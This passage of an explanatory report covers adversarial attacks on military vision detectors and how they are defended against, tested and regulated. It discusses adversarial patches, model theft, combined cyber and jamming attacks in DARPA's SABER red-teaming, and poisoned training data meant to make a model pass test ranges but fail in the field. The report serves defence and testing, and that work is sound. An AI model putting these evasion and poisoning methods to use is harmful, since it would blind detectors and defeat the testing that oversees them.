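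Even then, RAND's figures suggest little benefit. The full model scored 8 per cent against an attacker who had its weights, so switching to a spare that scored 10 to 12 per cent would recover perhaps two to four percentage points. Training every spare on all the data would avoid weakening them, but would not help much either, because a stolen model is a close stand-in for others trained in the same way. In RAND's tests, a close stand-in was almost as useful to the attacker as the exact model.

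The second defence scrambles the pixels in a secret order before the network receives them. Zhang and colleagues report that this made attacks much less effective however much the attacker knew about the model, but reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by 20 per cent. Networks of this kind recognise edges and textures from neighbouring pixels, which scrambling separates.

A detector would probably lose more accuracy than RAND's classifier did, because it also has to locate each object. The scrambling order must also stay secret, and on a captured drone it would be as exposed as the model's weights.

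### Checking at several sizes

RAND's more promising proposal is to enlarge or shrink each image and run a detector on every version, because a patch often fails when its size changes, as happened in the Jeep trial. If the software finds a truck in the half-size image but not in the full-size one, it can report the truck or send the image to a person.

Halving an image's height and width leaves a quarter of the pixels, so adding half-size and quarter-size copies increases the computing by only 31 per cent. A double-size copy adds 400 per cent and contains no new detail. Zhang and colleagues also propose keeping separate models for different scales, which would mean more training and more updates.

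They expect that a patch is extremely unlikely to work at every size, but they did not test the defence. Attackers already vary the size of a patch while computing it, and an attacker who knew which sizes the software checks could optimise for those, though the compromises this requires should still weaken the patch. The defence also causes more false alarms, since each extra size checked is another chance to mistake a shed for a truck.

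If several versions would take too many resources, RAND suggests using one model that works at the smallest possible scale, so that an attacker needs a very large pattern. A drone image has enough detail for this, since the truck still covers about 38 by 10 pixels when the image is shrunk to an eighth of its original size. A satellite image has too little, because even halving its size leaves the truck at only 14 by 4 pixels.

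### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion forces an attacker to deceive several different sensors, such as a camera, a radar and a receiver that picks up the vehicle's radio signals. It gives less protection if the sensors fail together.

Suppose an enemy hiding a truck can deceive each of three sensors 30 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three sensors miss the truck 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 per cent of the time. If the failures always coincide, all three miss it 30 per cent of the time, so the second and third sensors give no added protection against the attack.

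Even an infrequent shared cause of failure can make sensors much more likely to fail together. Suppose the truck is parked in a tunnel with its radio off 10 per cent of the time, which defeats all three sensors. Each sensor still fails 30 per cent of the time overall, and its remaining failures are independent. All three then miss the truck 11 per cent of the time, four times as often as they would if all their failures were independent.

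The owner must also choose how many sensors have to agree. The next table assumes that each sensor wrongly reports a truck at 5 per cent of empty sites, independently of the others.

| Report a truck if | Missed, independent failures | Missed, coinciding failures | False reports per 1,000 empty sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensor finds one | 2.7% | 30% | 143 |
| At least two find one | 21.6% | 30% | 7 |
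| All three find one | 65.7% | 30% | 0.1 |

The first rule suits a search for missile launchers, where missing one has very serious consequences and people can check the false reports. The last rule suits a weapon that fires without further review, but it lets the enemy hide a truck by fooling just one sensor. It also does not protect against a dummy that registers as a truck on all three sensors.

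Zhang and colleagues warn against simple majority voting, citing the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, and two of the three failed to identify the woman correctly as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement.

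The accident shows that different sensors can fail on the same unusual object. It is weaker evidence about voting, because the software seems to have relied on one sensor at a time without combining their outputs by vote. RAND's remedy is for the software to keep a running list of objects, match each new detection to one of them whatever its label, and build up evidence over time, which addresses the actual fault.

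Checking sensors against each other is easier on a car, where all the sensors observe the same street at once, than with satellites. If a camera satellite passes at ten o'clock and a radar satellite at two, a truck may have left in between. A rule that requires both satellites to detect the truck would then miss it even without an attack.

### People as a defence

If a patch hides a truck from the detector, an analyst who looks at the picture will usually still see the truck. But people who review only the detections, as in RAND's scenario, may never open that picture, so someone also has to check pictures in which the detector found nothing.

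If analysts checked a random 1 per cent of a million of those pictures, at a minute each, the work would take about 21 eight-hour shifts. An aircraft hidden at one airfield and photographed twice a day would have a 13 per cent chance of appearing in the sample within a week, and a 45 per cent chance within 30 days. Random checks are therefore a reasonable defence against a large pattern that takes weeks to paint, but are of little use against a truck that drives past once.

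Analysts are more likely to catch an attack if they review images where the software's results differ between sensors or image sizes, and images of airfields where they expect to see an aircraft. RAND also recommends watching for patterns in the software's failures, such as a road where detections suddenly stop. An enemy can fill the review queue by deliberately causing the software's results to differ.

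Overreliance is harder to measure than workload. People who supervise a machine that is nearly always right tend to stop checking it carefully. US investigators found that the safety driver in the Uber car had been looking at her phone. An analyst under time pressure may look at the screen and still approve whatever the system has marked.

Ordinary statistics would not reveal that a reviewer is approving every box, because if 95 per cent of the detector's boxes are correct, that reviewer is also right 95 per cent of the time. Supervisors can find out by adding known false boxes to the queue. If reviewers approve 40 out of 100, the review is removing only 60 per cent of false alarms. The test should also include pictures of trucks with no box around them, because a reviewer who is good at rejecting false boxes may still overlook a truck that the detector missed.

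## How militaries test vision systems against deliberate attack

Armed forces usually test a detector on its own, then inside the drone or ground station that will use it, and finally in the field. In the Pentagon's terms, engineers carry out developmental testing, and independent testers then carry out operational testing under realistic conditions. Each stage should include attacks, because an attack that works on the detector alone may fail on a flying drone, and the drone has other weaknesses that testing the detector alone would miss.

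### The model alone

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, took effect in December 2024 and covers operational tests of military AI. It divides the training and test images into four sets. Developers train the model on the first set and tune it with the second. Developers and testers share the third to measure the finished model. Only testers have access to the fourth, the independent test data, and none of its images may appear in the other sets.

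Withholding some test pictures from the developer protects the buyer from an inflated score. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a detector, each of which would find 80 per cent of trucks in the long run, and delivers the one that scores best on 400 shared pictures of trucks. Luck typically moves each score by about 2 points, so if the scores vary independently, the best will be about 84 per cent. On the withheld pictures, the same version will probably score about 80.

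The withheld set must also represent real operations and include out-of-distribution pictures, such as trucks painted in zebra stripes. A fixed set of pictures is not enough to test for adversarial patches, because someone has to compute a patch against the model or a stand-in. The manual gives robustness to adversarial inputs as an example of what testers should measure, but its detailed list for the model alone says only that tests "may include" performance under attack.

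The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. In the toy model from the first section, an attacker who can brighten or darken each of 10,000 pixels by one fixed amount has 2 to the power of 10,000 possible patterns to choose from, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Real detectors take larger images, and attackers can change those images in many more ways.

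Unlike the manual, the guidebook imposes no duties. It advises government test teams to join a project early and to supplement physical tests with formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has a stated property. Such proofs are appealing but can depend on narrow conditions, as with the certified patch defences described in the previous section.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has sponsored software for this stage, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). It is a collection of open-source tools for testing image classifiers and detectors, and three of them are especially relevant to overhead imagery:

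- DataEval examines the pictures themselves. It looks for duplicates, outliers and gaps in coverage, and measures how far new pictures have drifted from the training set.
- The Natural Robustness Toolkit imitates what a different camera, altitude or focus would do to a picture, including the change in ground sample distance.
- HEART computes attacks on the model, including adversarial patches. It builds on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which DARPA's GARD programme supported.

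A tester runs the detector on the original and altered pictures and compares its mean average precision (mAP) on each. If the tester coarsens a picture from 3 to 12 centimetres per pixel and then pastes in a patch, the patch is sharper than a real camera would record it, and the test overstates the attack's strength. Pasting the patch first and then simulating the camera gives a fairer result. Even then, the test doesn't account for the effects of printing and weather, or the difficulty of fixing the patch to a roof.

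Model theft requires a separate test. ExecutiveBiz's *CTC, West Point's RRC Partner on AI Security Assessment Tool* describes software that tries to steal models to find which architectures and training methods are most vulnerable. The software will also show how well privacy techniques hide the training data. A buyer can use such a tool to compare two models before a purchase, but not to predict whether an enemy will get close enough to query the chosen one.

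### The model inside the system

The manual sets stricter requirements for the complete system. Tests must cover how the model interacts with the other components and with its human users. Testers must also consider what happens when engineers compress or convert the model for different hardware. For example, a drone's small processor may run a version with rounded weights. A pattern that fools the original model could work better or worse on that version, so testers need to attack the version installed on the drone.

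At this stage, testers also have to assess whether operators can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and respond when it behaves unexpectedly. For a detector, a sensible test would hide a few trucks from the software and time how long the operator takes to realise that something is wrong. Under the manual, testers should also support safeguards for fielded systems, such as a way to return to an earlier version of the model.

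Its strongest requirement for testing against attacks comes under live fire testing, which traditionally meant shooting at vehicles and aircraft to see whether they and their crews would survive. For AI systems, this testing must now include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Evasion means deceiving the model, for example with a patch, and interrogation means querying it for information. Testers must also consider weaknesses in the data, the model and the sensors.

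The manual's wording leaves many decisions to the people who plan each test. The glossary defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, which describes an ordinary use of AI rather than the theft of a model. The manual sets no pass mark and does not specify how much the simulated attacker should know. A team could try one published patch on one truck and report that it had tested evasion, although the manual's general requirement for scientific rigour would give a reviewer grounds to object.

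The manual's December 2024 text excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The guidebook also leaves generative AI to later releases. A conventional detector falls under the manual, but a tracker that passes its detections to one of the vision-language models described earlier would fall partly outside it. The weakness to misleading signs would be in the vision-language model, which has no agreed test procedure.

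In February 2026, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued separate rules for testing against computer intrusion. Manual 5000.103, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), covers all the department's systems and gives AI one row in a table of things an attacker might target. The two manuals treat attacks on models differently.

| Attack | Manual 5000.101 (2024) | AI row of Manual 5000.103 (2026) |
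|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Tests must include it | Testers should consider it |
| Evasion, such as a patch | Tests must include it | Not named |
| Interrogation by queries | Tests must include it | Not named |
| Extraction | Tests must include it | Testers should consider it |

The cyber manual's row also mentions "altered analytics and other attacks", which is broad enough to include a patch. But the manual's test teams specialise in breaking into networks, and an attacker can use a printed patch without doing that. If a programme leaves attacks on its detector to the cyber team, the patch on the roof could easily go untested.

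Other parts of the cyber manual are also useful for testing vision systems. Testers are not allowed to leave a component out of the plan because they know it will fail. They must examine the effects of several weaknesses exploited at once. They must also reassess the risk after recurring software releases, and a retrained detector should count as one. Before an attack begins, they may search the system for malicious code and signs of earlier intrusions.

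The manual also provides for purple team testing, in which attackers and defenders work together for part of the test. This suits a detector well, because a truck hidden from the detector raises no alert and the defenders may not notice anything happened. If the attackers tell them which trucks they hid, the defenders can check whether any of their records would have revealed the attack.

### Red teams in the field

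A red team tests a system by attacking it as an enemy would. Red teaming of AI hardly existed when DARPA launched its SABER programme in March 2025. Bastian, the programme's manager, said the Pentagon lacked guidelines for certifying AI red teams, suitable test grounds, adequate tools, and procedures for planning an attack from start to finish. Cybersecurity testers had all of these to some degree.

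DARPA's *SABER* page concludes that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". This is an argument for funding a programme, not a measurement, but evidence from outdoor trials supports it. In a call for proposals, Bastian treats published attack success rates as an upper bound and asks how close an enemy could come to them when the light, weather, distance and viewing angle keep changing.

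That reading is reasonable for a single attack, but combined attacks could be more effective than any one alone. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian says the agency has not fully explored how an enemy could combine methods to cause real harm. SABER brings together physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare techniques, which can reach any of the eight points on Bastian's map. For example, a cyber specialist could steal the weights of a drone's vision model, an AI specialist could use them to compute a patch, and a third specialist could print the patch in ink that resists glare. A jammer could then cut the operator's link so that no person sees the patch on the video.

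The programme counts only damage done through the AI. Stealing weights or corrupting a sensor's data to mislead the model is allowed, but taking over a vehicle's steering directly is not. This keeps the results specific to AI, although a real enemy would use whichever method was easier.

SABER plans two exercises, each lasting nine months, with field experiments in months one, three, six and nine.

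| | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Driverless ground vehicle | Small rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Cameras, possibly thermal |
| Red team's aim | Reduce its average speed | Make its reconnaissance or strike mission fail |

The red team starts each exercise with existing tools to establish a baseline. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the team must deal with several sensors at once and will work with different levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which presumably means the attacker cannot query the model. If the exercises use the same attacks at each level, they could show how much secrecy helps a defender in the field. RAND could only estimate this through computer tests on small images.

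The exercises will also test poisoned training data, with no guarantee that the defenders will train on it. A real enemy would face the same uncertainty.

### How SABER keeps score

Bastian's briefing proposes a single score for the red team:

R = 1 ÷ (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled so that they can be added to P. The weights a, b and c add up to 1. A higher R means a more effective red team. The goal is to raise R by 40 per cent between the first and last experiments of each exercise.

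Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 10 metres a second to 4, so P is 0.4. If T is 0.5, C is 0.3 and the three weights are equal, R is 2.5. If the team then halves the time it takes to prepare the attack, T falls to 0.25 and the score, R, improves by 26 per cent to about 3.2, although the attack does no more damage than before.

That is a fair way to judge a red team, since an enemy would also value speed, but it is a poor measure of how secure the vehicle is. The briefing suggests 1/R as a rough guide to risk, but 1/R falls as attacks become cheaper, faster and more damaging, so a lower figure would mean a higher risk. For the drone, the briefing also uses the mission failure rate to measure performance under attack, which would lower the red team's score when the team causes more failures. Using the mission success rate instead would solve this.

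A buyer would learn more from seeing P, T and C separately, because an attack that stops every drone but takes a month to prepare requires different precautions from one that stops a fifth of them and takes an hour.

### Awards and results

BAE Systems won a $3.9 million SABER contract in early February 2026, and Lockheed Martin won one worth $4.7 million later that month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company that also worked on the Natural Robustness Toolkit, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. It is developing physical attacks and will take part in field tests.

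No results from the exercises are publicly known, largely because of their timing. DARPA had expected to start in November 2025, but the first known awards came in February 2026. Even if the first exercise had begun that month, its final experiment would have taken place around November 2026. Secrecy may delay publication much longer, because participants need at least a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any paper before release.

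SABER will also not test detectors that search satellite images for aircraft, because its systems operate on the ground or fly at fairly low altitude. Bastian expects the methods to carry over to new battlefield systems because the two exercises differ in viewpoint, sensors and movement. The planning and teamwork may carry over to satellite detectors, but the patches are much less likely to, because satellite images are so much coarser.

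The programme doesn't develop defences either. The red team will give feedback to the systems' owners, but someone else has to pay for the repairs and then repeat the attacks to see whether the repairs worked.

### The office that reviews the tests

In its March 2025 answers, DARPA listed the Pentagon's operational test office first among the organisations it hoped would take over SABER's methods. Two months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called some of the office's functions redundant and ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46.

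Under Manual 5000.101, test organisations in the armed services plan and run the tests, so the cuts did not directly remove the people who fly the drones and place the patches. The central office, which issued the manual, reviews plans and reports for the programmes it oversees and decides on exceptions. With half the staff and the same number of programmes, each person there would have about twice as many to review.

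This matters more for AI than for a familiar weapon, because the manual leaves so much unspecified. If a plan proposes one old patch as its entire evasion test, a knowledgeable reviewer has to notice and send it back. The office would also have to write the missing procedures for generative AI. It is not publicly known how many AI tests have become weaker since the cuts. A smaller office could still do this work well if it kept its AI specialists.

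### Fifty-nine clean trials

The manual sets no pass mark, so a programme has to choose one. Suppose a buyer will accept a drone's detector only if tests show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a particular patch hides a truck from it at most 5 per cent of the time. The testers first define what counts as a successful attack, for example that the detector misses the truck during a whole approach but finds the same truck without the patch.

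The testers can calculate how many trials they need with the zero-success formula used for the outdoor trials. If the patch really worked 5 per cent of the time, the chance of no successes would be 5.1 per cent in 58 independent trials and 4.8 per cent in 59. They therefore need 59 trials without a success to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

Successive video frames do not count as independent trials. Testers need to change the approach, the light and the truck's position between trials, and preferably use several trucks and printed copies of the patch. SABER's field events last at least seven days, and completing 59 trials in a seven-day event would mean running more than eight a day. Reducing the limit from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would require 299 trials, or about five weeks at the same rate.

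A test that fails a system after a single successful attack also rejects many good systems. The table shows how many trials testers need if they allow a few successful attacks, and how often a system would pass if the patch's true success rate were 2 per cent.

| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the 2 per cent system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |

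Testers must choose the row before they start. If they plan 59 trials, see one attack succeed and then extend the test to 93, they give a bad system a second chance to pass, and the result no longer has 95 per cent confidence. A supplier with a good detector benefits from the longer test because the shorter one will reject some good systems, but a buyer with one week on the range may have to accept those rejections.

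### An enemy chooses the attack

Passing the test supports a claim only about the attacks the testers tried. The calculation assumes the trials are a fair sample of what the system will face, but an enemy looks for the attack that works best and uses it every time.

Suppose testers try ten different patches six times each and none succeeds in the 60 trials. They can say with 95 per cent confidence that a patch picked at random from the ten succeeds less than 5 per cent of the time. But any one patch has been tried only six times, so it could still have a success rate of up to 39 per cent. An enemy who found a patch that effective would use it and ignore the other nine. To show with the same confidence that every one of the ten succeeds less than 5 per cent of the time, the testers would need 59 trials of each without a success, or 590 in all.

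Even 590 trials with ten patches set no statistical limit on the success rate of an eleventh. The red team's skill therefore matters as much as the number of flights. A clean result is much better evidence when the attackers had the model's weights, knew the defences and spent weeks searching for a weakness than when they copied a patch from an old paper. The test report should state what the attackers knew, how long they worked and which ideas they abandoned.

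Computers can do much of the search for effective attack designs. A team could try 10,000 designs against the model alone, run the best 20 in a simulator that includes the camera and tracker, and test only the best two in flight. The team could miss a design that does badly in simulation but would work outdoors.

A test result is less useful once the model has been retrained. Manual 5000.101 notes that the same training data can produce a different model each time, so 59 trials of the old version without a failure do not prove that the new one is safe. A unit that retrains its detector every two weeks cannot repeat the whole test for each update. It could instead rerun the computer-based attacks and fly a smaller set of trials each time, and save the full test for major changes.

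An attacker can also design an attack to escape detection during testing. The SABER call for proposals gives the example of an intruder who poisons training data so that a model fails in one environment but still performs well on test ranges. Such a model could pass all 59 trials at a desert range in California and then miss trucks in a pine forest. Withholding the test pictures from developers is not enough if the attacker knows where the flights will take place, so testers should also vary the location and keep it secret until the model is final.

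## What procurement rules and contracts require

The contract determines whether the supplier must hand over a detector's weights, without which a red team cannot attack them, and whether the buyer can refuse a detector that fails a test, without which the failure doesn't matter. Governments have written many rules on AI security since 2024, but most protect the supplier's computers and files. Few would require anyone to show that a detector still finds a truck whose crew has painted it to avoid detection.

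### From a law to a delivered detector

In the United States, Congress can order the Pentagon to make AI more secure, and the Pentagon then writes a policy that binds its own staff. To bind suppliers, the Pentagon adds a clause to its contracting rulebook, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), or writes the requirement into an individual contract. The supplier provides evidence, such as a test report, and an official accepts or rejects the product. The buyer should decide again whenever the supplier changes the model.

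A requirement can be dropped at any of these steps. Under Manual 5000.101, Pentagon testers are to try evasion attacks, but if the contract does not require the supplier to deliver the model's weights, they may have to compute their adversarial patches on a substitute model. If the main contractor buys its detector from a smaller firm, the contract must also require the contractor to put the same clause in its subcontract.

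A presidential order told US agencies to buy only "unbiased" language models, and a White House memorandum of December 2025 turned the order into purchasing rules. The Pentagon then issued standard contract wording that gives a contractor 15 business days to answer a written complaint about an output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. The General Services Administration (GSA), the main civilian purchasing agency, has its own language model clause, which took effect in October 2026. Contractors must give notice of model changes and pass some duties to subcontractors, even if another company controls the model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). Neither set of rules covers an ordinary detector, and the Pentagon has no publicly known standard clause on painted patterns.

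Contracts also often fail to specify how to treat model updates. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) raises the question of whether retraining a model after the award counts as routine maintenance or as a change outside the contract. If it counts as maintenance, a supplier could replace the detector that passed the test with one that nobody has tested against attacks. According to the article, a supplier who implies that a model has been validated in untested conditions also risks a fraud claim under the False Claims Act. Suppliers therefore have good reason not to promise "robustness" unless the contract specifies how to measure it.

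### Sections 1512 and 1513

Two sections of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, deal directly with AI security. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required the Pentagon to put a department-wide policy into effect within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must address threats such as model tampering, model extraction and supply chain attacks, and set standards for testing and monitoring. The Pentagon also had to review its existing practices and report the gaps to Congress by 31 August.

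Section 1513 extends the effort to suppliers. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon must develop a security framework that covers data poisoning, "adversarial tampering", theft and disloyal staff. It must then amend the DFARS, or take similar action, so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host its AI follow the framework. The framework protects weights, training data, source code and the software used to evaluate a model. However, the section defines a covered company as one that has an agreement with the Pentagon itself, so it may exclude a labelling firm hired by another contractor, although that firm's staff could poison the data.

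The strictest rules are meant for the most capable AI systems, which interest hackers most. They may not cover a 50-megabyte truck detector, even if missing one missile launcher would do more harm than the theft of a much larger model. But the section also calls for security in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering could cause, so the Pentagon could justify including small detectors.

Neither section names adversarial patches or evasion. Some summaries make the coverage sound broader than it is. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* lists "adversarial attacks" among the risks in Section 1512, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning, but the section contains neither phrase. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) describes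 adversarial tampering as deliberately compromising hardware, software, data or processes. An enemy crew that paints its own truck to evade detection does none of these. The list in Section 1512 is a minimum, so the Pentagon could add evasion, but the law does not clearly require it to.

Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, doubt that the Pentagon will weigh the two evenly. They cite a memorandum of 9 January 2026 in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

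By early December 2026, neither the policy nor the framework appeared to be public. Section 1513 requires a progress report by 16 June but sets no deadline for the framework. The Pentagon may have sent its reports to Congress privately, or issued a policy that it has not published. Until contracts include a clause implementing it, Section 1513 places no new duty on suppliers.

Section 1533 of the same act requires a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. The method is due by June 2027, and the assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. A detector retrained every two weeks would go through 53 versions between the act's passage and January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues also note that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A detector that a few dozen targeting specialists rely on could escape assessment.

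### The suspended audits

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to base its AI framework, as far as feasible, on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC is a scheme for checking whether contractors protect sensitive unclassified information on their own networks. At its second level, a company must meet 110 requirements from the standards agency NIST, covering areas such as access, encryption and record-keeping. Companies have been assessing themselves since November 2025. A second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have introduced outside assessors.

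The Pentagon suspended that phase on 13 July 2026. Small suppliers had complained about costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for an audit, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*. A memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove the outside audits from contracts. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company told Congress at a hearing on 18 November that it had been quoted just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee. The pause was still in force at that time, although a task force had outlined reforms.

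Despite the suspension, companies must still meet the NIST requirements and report breaches, and the government will inspect some companies, according to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). But an AI framework attached to CMMC today would rely largely on suppliers' reports about themselves.

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants CMMC to be more dynamic and depend less on assessments at a single moment, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That would suit AI models, which change often. But CMMC reached contracts almost six years after the defence act for fiscal 2020 began it, and at that pace the AI rules ordered in December 2025 would reach contracts in late 2031.

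### A secure server and a painted truck

Even if a supplier meets all 110 requirements, an audit of its network provides no evidence that its detector will find a truck painted to fool it. Without stealing the supplier's weights or touching its training images, an enemy can compute a pattern that fools a public detector, paint it on a truck and hope that it fools the supplier's detector too. In RAND's experiment with small pictures, keeping the model secret weakened attacks only modestly, though secrecy would probably help more with a military detector.

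CMMC may not fully protect a model's weights. It applies to information that the government classes as controlled, and contractors told Congress that agencies mark such information inconsistently. If nobody treats a file of weights as controlled, a company could pass its audit and still keep the file on a less secure machine.

Separate security and safety reviews can easily miss attacks on an AI vision system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by staff from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, describes how this can happen. A penetration-testing team looks for familiar software flaws and ignores altered images. A safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable but does not consider that an adversarial patch could make it move dangerously. Each group approves the part it reviewed, so the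 robot passes both reviews without being tested against the patch.

One proposal is an assurance case, a structured argument that a stated claim is true, with evidence for each part. The claim might be that a drone's detector finds trucks on roads in daylight, including trucks that an enemy with a copy of the model has painted to avoid detection. Network audits would provide evidence about tampering, backdoor scans about training, and flight trials about the painted trucks. If any trials were missing, the assurance case would show a claim without evidence.

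The argument's weak point is its scope. The top-level claim covers a system only "while operating within its defined scope", and a supplier could define that scope as trucks in standard army colours. The argument might then be sound but of little use in Ukraine. The buyer therefore has to write the scope, or at least refuse one that leaves out what an enemy might do.

### What the fiscal 2027 act may add

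Congress was still negotiating the act for fiscal 2027, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The House bill would create a department-wide programme for reporting, analysing and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to War on the Rocks' comparison of the two bills. That could help with painted patterns, because a unit that noticed its system failing to detect trucks would have somewhere to report it. The House also wants a framework for deploying AI rapidly.

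Section 1645 of the Senate bill also orders a strategy for "adversarial artificial intelligence", which could mean attacks on AI or the AI that enemies use. Section 1652, listed by Bill Sponsor, concerns an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials", presumably a list of a system's components. If the list names the pretrained network and image sets used to build a detector, a buyer could quickly find every system built with a poisoned network or image set.

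Section 1634 covers insider threats at large AI contractors and resembles a separate Senate bill introduced in September. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) says that the separate bill would make companies report acute national security risks within 72 hours and disclose incidents such as theft or manipulation of a model. It would apply only to companies that have or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. Many small drone makers would be exempt. As publicly described, neither chamber's bill requires a supplier to show that its detector resists an adversarial patch.

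### Approval schemes in Britain, NATO and Europe

Britain's main policy is the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024). Like Pentagon policy, it binds the ministry, whose project teams must write its requirements into their contracts with suppliers. Each defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for AI. The policy covers many kinds of AI, so it sets no pass mark for a detector.

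NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for protection against interference, manipulation and sabotage, and for security certification that includes stress tests. NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard in February 2023. There is no publicly known NATO certificate showing that a military detector withstood attack.

The US geospatial agency, NGA, announced a pilot scheme in 2024 to accredit AI models that analyse imagery. This scheme most closely fits the detectors that search satellite images, but its detailed criteria do not appear to be public. Section 6603 of the fiscal 2026 act also requires testing standards for AI used by the intelligence agencies, including for object detection. The qualities to be tested, as quoted by WilmerHale, range from performance and safety to fairness and lawfulness. They do not include resistance to attack, though testers could cover it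 under safety or trustworthiness.

The EU's AI Act is the most explicit about deliberate attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have suitable measures against poisoned data and adversarial examples, but the act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The same detection software could be high-risk when police use it to spot people crossing a border, but would be exempt if used only by an army to spot trucks.

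The most independent assessor is EASA, the European civil aviation safety agency, which decides whether the evidence for a new design is good enough and neither builds nor flies the aircraft. In guidance from 2024, it asks applicants to identify security threats specific to machine learning, deal with them and check that the measures work. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA does not certify military aircraft, and it is unclear whether a false runway painted on the ground would count as a threat to information security.

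| Scheme | Deliberate attack named? | Evidence | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Sections 1512 and 1513 | Poisoning, tampering and theft, but not evasion | Left to the policy and framework | The Pentagon, with suppliers assessing their own networks for now |
| Britain's JSP 936 | Yes, as a security risk | Risk assessments and tests over the system's life | The ministry's own officials |
| NATO | Yes, in its strategy | Certification standard in development since 2023 | Mainly each member state |
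| NGA accreditation | Not in its public description | A standard evaluation of each model | NGA |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but military systems are excluded | Technical documents and a conformity assessment | The supplier or an outside body |
| European civil aviation | Yes, as threats to information security | Proof that protective measures work | EASA |

The AI Act lists the relevant attacks and EASA has the right kind of assessor, but neither covers military detectors. The schemes that do cover them leave the difficult decisions to the buyer.

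### Buying quickly or demanding proof

There is also a strong security argument for approving updates quickly. In the earlier example of repainting and retraining, each new pattern worked for 14 days, so a crew that repainted every 60 days had a working pattern 23 per cent of the time. If officials took another 30 days to approve each update as safe, that would rise to 73 per cent.

American policy currently favours speed. The January memorandum includes an "AI Model Parity" requirement, which is meant to give the armed forces new models within 30 days of their public release (Courtney, 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its purchasing procedures so that it could bring in the most advanced models quickly. Heavy paperwork drives out small companies, some of which may have the best detector.

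The argument for requiring proof that an update works is that nobody is alerted when the model misses a truck, so a rushed update could weaken every drone in the field without anyone reporting a problem. Retraining on images from the front also gives the enemy a way to influence the model, and each shortcut leaves less time to detect any tampering.

A buyer could test the first version thoroughly, then approve a faster procedure for later ones so that proof doesn't take 30 days each time. Computed attacks would run overnight, an official would compare the scores with the previous version's, and every drone would keep the old model in case the new one failed. If this took two days, the crew in the example would benefit 27 per cent of the time instead of 23. That is a small drawback for a quick check that can catch a badly weakened update, though it could still miss a subtle backdoor.

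Kapusta and colleagues argue that clear requirements speed up buying, because developers know from the start what evidence they will need. That seems right for painted patterns, since a supplier told only to make its detector "robust" may spend a year collecting the wrong evidence.

### A requirement that testers could check

A programme can write a patch test into its own contract as a performance requirement without waiting for Section 1513. The table shows what such a requirement might contain for a drone used to find trucks. The numbers are only examples.

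| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
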